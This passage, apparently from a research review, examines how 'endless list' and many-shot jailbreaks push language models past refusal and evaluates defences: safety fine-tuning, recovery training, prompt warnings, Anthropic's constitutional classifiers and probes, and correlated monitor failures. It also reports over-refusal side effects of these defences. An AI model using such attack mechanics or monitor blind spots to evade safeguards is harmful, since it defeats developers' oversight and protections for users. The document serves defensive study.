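The continuation-cue experiments are closer to the question but still far from answering it. Deng and colleagues stopped every reply after 32 tokens because refusal or compliance normally shows early. At about ten tokens an entry, the colour list would only get as far as C. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the balance between the heads shifts as a list gets longer, which is the most important thing to know about an endless list. Both models are also several generations old, and the roles of the heads may differ in newer models, as they already do between LLaMA and Qwen.

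The prompts also differ in content. The cue followed an explicit harmful request, which could activate the safety heads from the start. The colour list may contain nothing that activates them at first, so if they were inactive at "apron", that would not mean that continuation heads had overpowered them.

With those limits, the findings favour competing objectives over the other theories for this jailbreak. The model contains some components that push towards an answer and others that push towards refusal, and changing either group changes the outcome. This was not a demanding test, though, because almost any theory would predict that, among ten influential heads, some raise the success rate and others lower it.

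Mismatched generalisation explains the continuation cue less well. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat identified 89% of the harmful requests when asked directly, and Yin and colleagues found that signals of harm persisted inside the model during successful jailbreaks, so the models had not simply failed to notice the harm. Mismatched generalisation is still a plausible explanation for a list that never states its topic.

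There is some indirect support for the shallow alignment theory, because the cue took effect at the start of the reply, where most of the refusal happens according to that theory. *HARC* (2026) reports that in some successful jailbreaks a strong refusal signal appeared while the model was writing, but too late to change the course of the reply. That finding is consistent with the evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

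Induction heads and function-vector heads are a plausible mechanism for the Bayesian theory, since they could let a model pick up a pattern from its input. Deng and colleagues do not report whether any of their continuation heads are of either kind. If some are, learning a pattern would be directly linked to resisting refusal, and researchers could track those heads from one list entry to the next.

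## Tests of the developers' defences

Developers can defend a model by changing its training, by altering or checking prompts before the model reads them, or by checking the response as the model writes it. Researchers have tested all of these on many-shot jailbreaks or mixed collections of jailbreaks. None of the results below gives a separate figure for endless lists, so any conclusion about such lists is an inference.

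### Training on many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues used their power law to study the effect of safety training. Training can protect the model by raising C, the level of the curve, or by lowering α, its slope. In the earlier example with C = 8 and α = 0.5, the negative log-probability reaches 1 after 64 examples. Doubling C would raise that number to 256, and halving α would raise it to 4,096. If α were zero, no number of examples would be enough.

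The researchers tracked the curve during ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning, which both raised its level without reducing its slope. They then trained models directly on many-shot prompts. One dataset paired prompts of up to ten examples with harmless responses, and the tests used prompts of up to 30 examples. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning penalised a smaller Claude 2.0 model for harmful responses to prompts of up to ten examples. In both experiments, harmful answers started out less likely, but adding examples still made them more likely, with the slope largely unchanged.

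Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher level may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts. They did not rule out that a different kind of training could lower the slope, but in the first version of the paper they warned that the attack possibly "cannot be fully mitigated". Their experiments tracked the probabilities of set answers, which are of little use for judging over-refusal. Training does have the clear advantage of adding no computation to each reply.

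A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported that training could flatten the slope. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the 2024 study, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations and harmless number sequences, included to preserve the model's ability to follow patterns. Ackerman and Panickssery also tested an input defence that removes the markers separating a user's turns from an assistant's, because these markers may lead the model to treat a pasted conversation as real.

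The table gives the share of replies to their longest prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judges, considered appropriate:

| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

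The second judge, GPT-4, gave similar figures, except that it considered 46% of the insult replies appropriate with the markers removed.

Fine-tuning reduced the slope to about zero for insults. For the first set of harmful questions, it made the slope shallower, but harmful answers still grew more probable with each example. Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks on that set would start to work again at about four times the length they tested. They stopped at 8,192 tokens, which they describe as the model's limit, although Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of about 128,000 tokens.

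The two studies disagree about the slope, and Ackerman and Panickssery think this is because their training data included prompts without the standard markers. The number of examples in the prompts may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on eight to 65 and tested on up to 48, so their tests stayed within the range of the training. Their later result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to resist patterns of the lengths it saw in training, but weaker evidence about longer ones.

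The fine-tuning had mild side effects. On 200 harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original. It also did just as well at learning a rule from examples of ones and zeros, which is some evidence that a developer can remove the weakness without damaging in-context learning. However, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies in ordinary conversations, it preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

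### Teaching a model to stop midway

A model that can resist harmful examples in its prompt may still produce a harmful item in a list it writes itself, possibly after many harmless ones. Qi and colleagues tried to counter shallow alignment by training a model to stop after a response has started to become harmful.

Their recovery examples contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. For the colour-shy model, an example might read "A ripe lemon is yellow and a ripe lime is I can't discuss colours." The text is deliberately abrupt. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

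0.2 × average of [−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(original answer | harmless request)].

The first term used 256 recovery examples. The second kept the model close to its previous answers on harmless requests.

To test the result, they supplied the opening of a harmful answer and measured how often the model went on to complete it harmfully:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
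|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against other kinds of jailbreak, though less evenly. One attack's success rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. In a test of general usefulness, the model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This suggests a small loss of quality, but the test does not measure over-refusal directly.

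Recovery training is relevant to a list because it gives the model practice at declining partway through a reply, which ordinary refusal examples do not. If the list reaches "L is for lemon, a sour yellow fruit", the model needs to stop there or at the next entry. But the training only partly matches this case. At ten tokens an entry, its 100-token range would end at about J, just before the lemon entry. The training examples also follow a harmful request and are harmful from the first token, whereas the list follows a harmless request and has eleven harmless entries. A developer would probably need examples that become harmful at different points, together with long harmless lists that run to the end, so that the model does not learn to abandon lists in general. Qi and colleagues did not test either kind of example.

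According to *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), Zhang and colleagues proposed another method in 2024. The model can generate a special reset marker, which deletes everything it has written and starts the reply again. On the colour list, a reset would delete the apron and the bucket along with the lemon. It would also come too late to hide the colour from a user who had watched the text appear. The marker is a token, so on a list it has to become more probable than the next entry, just as a refusal does.

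*Any-Depth Alignment* detected safety information deep in responses, and this information could also help to stop a list midway. The study checked for it every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into a response. If each list entry took ten tokens, the same schedule would mean a check every two or three entries for the first fifty. However, the responses were answers to ordinary requests rather than lists, and a check works only if software acts on the result.

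### Changing the prompt

Software can also alter a prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried two such changes on prompts with 205 examples, using questions about deception. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they put examples of refusals at the start of the prompt, it still succeeded 54% of the time. When they instead put warnings about jailbreaking before and after the prompt, the success rate fell to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts.

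The Bayesian explanation would roughly predict the small effect of the refusal examples if the harmful examples heavily outnumbered them. The effect of the warnings is harder to explain by counting examples, because a short warning outweighed 205 examples. A model may treat a warning as an instruction, or as strong evidence that it should not follow the pattern in the examples.

Added text takes little compute to process, but Anil and colleagues did not test how the warnings affected harmless prompts. The warnings could easily lead a model to treat an ordinary request as suspicious. The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures* describes a defence that classifies the prompt and then modifies it. Classifying prompts first could limit the side effects by adding warnings only to suspicious ones, but the paper's 2% figure is for warnings alone.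 In their post for general readers, Anil and colleagues say that Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place and had privately shared details of the attack with competitors.

An endless list might weaken these defences in ways the tests could not detect. A request to continue an alphabet contains few examples and no obvious sign of an attack, so a classifier may not add a warning. If it does, the warning stays at the start of the conversation while the reply grows longer. Removing the conversation markers would not affect the colour list, which has none. Ackerman and Panickssery also suspect that this defence worked partly because their small model struggled to recognise the pattern without the markers, so it may be less effective in larger models. OpenAI's filters for repeated tokens would not affect a list whose words keep changing.

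### Checking the response as it appears

An output classifier avoids some of these difficulties because it judges what the model has written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content is allowed. A language model uses the rules to generate harmless and harmful examples, and the researchers train two classifiers on these examples, one for prompts and one for responses.

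The output classifier estimates after each token how likely it is that the complete response will be harmful. During training, the researchers compare each of these estimates with a label for the whole response. By the end of training, the score after t tokens is the highest estimate so far:

score(t) = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t).

This matches how the system works in use, since it cannot reverse a decision to stop. Suppose a classifier for the colour-shy model stops a response when the score passes 50%. The score might be 1% after "A is for apron", 30% after "L is for lemon, a sour" and 95% after "yellow", so the system would stop the response at "yellow".

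The output classifier in this system doesn't see the prompt, and it doesn't need to recognise the trick there. "A sour yellow fruit" breaks the rule whether the user asked about lemons, requested a story or started an alphabet. A long run of entries also doesn't prompt the classifier to continue the list, because its task is to produce a score rather than the next entry. It could still fail if long lists look very different from its training examples, which is a form of mismatched generalisation.

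Long responses also create more chances for a false alarm. A hypothetical classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless entries, independently of one another, would stop about 2.6% of harmless 26-entry lists and 63% of harmless 1,000-entry lists, so an over-refusal rate measured on ordinary conversations may not apply to a very long list.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a deliberately strict prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a field. The goal was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the largest reward was $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about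 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for general use.

The researchers then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. They tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used methods and text changes absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

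The closest evidence on sequences concerns many-shot prompts. Sharma and colleagues say that the output classifier mitigates them, and none of the successful attacks on the prototype used one. The second finding is encouraging but weak evidence by itself, because the attackers chose their own methods and may have put little effort into many-shot prompts.

### When several checks fail together

A monitor gets a new chance to catch a bad list at every bad item. Suppose that it catches each bad item with a probability of 20%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of 20 bad items is

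0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

If the errors coincide completely, so that a monitor that misses the first item also misses the rest, the chance of missing all 20 items is 80%. The average catch rate per item is still 20%. A monitor that catches 40% of bad items on half of all topics and none on the other half also averages 20%, and it misses all 20 items about half the time.

Items in the same list are likely to be similar in topic and format, so a monitor that misses one will probably miss others. A longer list therefore helps the monitor less than the first calculation implies. Even if the monitor's errors were independent, an average of four bad items would appear on an endless list before it caught one. This may not matter much for a list of colours, but it could if one item contained something dangerous.

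A second monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 80% of bad lists from beginning to end, and their errors are independent, 64% of the lists get past both. If they miss the same lists, the figure stays at 80% and the second monitor adds nothing.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provide evidence on this point from Anthropic's next system. They compared separate classifiers with a linear probe, which computes a score from the internal state of the protected model:

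score at token t = W · (internal state at t) + b.

Training sets the probe's weights W and constant b. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each score, so the measured benefit may be slightly too large, although they report that equal weights did almost as well.

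The probe's training also deals with text that turns harmful midway. Imagine two lists with the same entries from A to K, after which one continues with a yellow lemon and the other with a ladder. Each training label applies to a whole text, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared entries, although nothing in them is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight in training that depends on its score, z:

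weight of token t = e^(z_t) / sum of e^z over all scored tokens.

If the token before the lemon scores −3 and "yellow" scores 4, "yellow" gets about 1,100 times as much weight. So the probe can learn to give low scores up to K and a high score at L. During training, the scores are averages over 16 tokens, so one stray value is less likely to stop a harmless response.

### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the 2025 output classifier, which processed only the response, with an "exchange" classifier that processes both the question and the response, because some responses are clearly harmful only when one knows the question. The new classifier updates its classification one batch of tokens at a time. This improved protection but required 50% more compute.

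To reduce computation, the researchers used a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one on suspicious exchanges. In the final system, a probe does the first check with almost no extra computation, because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The researchers compared four systems by having people attack them with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

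| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

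The saving in computation is large and easy to verify from the design. The final system's lead in robustness is less certain because it is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the 2025 design and the final system were equally vulnerable at every attempt, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, the figure is about 4.5%. Both calculations generously treat attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands of related attempts.

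The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the 2025 design. They compare the final system's rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which suggests a fall of almost 90%, but that figure came from a different set of rules and only 5,000 conversations. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the exchange and two-stage classifiers.

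### Layers, and who tests them

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but another may cover them. They tested this on a random tenth of the prompts from their contest. An unrestricted model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had altered the questions so much. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

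When a prompt asks for an endless list, each layer of defence could catch what another misses. The prompt classifier might miss a request that names no topic, and the model might continue past the point where it would normally refuse, but the output classifier could still flag the first harmful entry. A method such as Head Competition Steering could add another layer by making refusal more likely at each token. No published test has measured how these layers perform together on an endless list.

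Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that sells the model. Its researchers designed both classifier systems, chose the questions, set the rewards and used language models to score the answers. In the 2025 contest, some long responses scored highly because they contained so much technical detail, although Sharma and colleagues considered many of them much less useful than an unrestricted model's answers. The same flaw could inflate the score of a long list.

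The newer study also tested the systems under different conditions. The 2025 design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4 and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and questions for the two-stage system. They argue that the choice of protected model matters little because the classifier provides most of the protection, but Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about comparing success rates from different tests still applies.

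No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. They do not publish separate results for each group, so readers cannot compare the outside tests with Anthropic's own.

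Faults can also arise outside the classifier. In the 2025 contest, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, enough for twelve more list entries at ten tokens each. The contest exposed the error, which is an argument for testing the whole service and not just the classifier's accuracy.

The tests also cover a narrow subject. Both systems were trained and attacked on questions about weapons, so their results are weak evidence of how they would handle a list that drifts into insults or private information. Sharma and colleagues name few-shot prompts, role play and encoded text among the methods that participants tried, but do not mention counts, alphabetical lists or repeated words. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison gives one vulnerability rate for each system, with no breakdown by type of jailbreak. With fairly little extra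 work, a developer could report results for lists separately, along with the point at which the classifier stopped each response.
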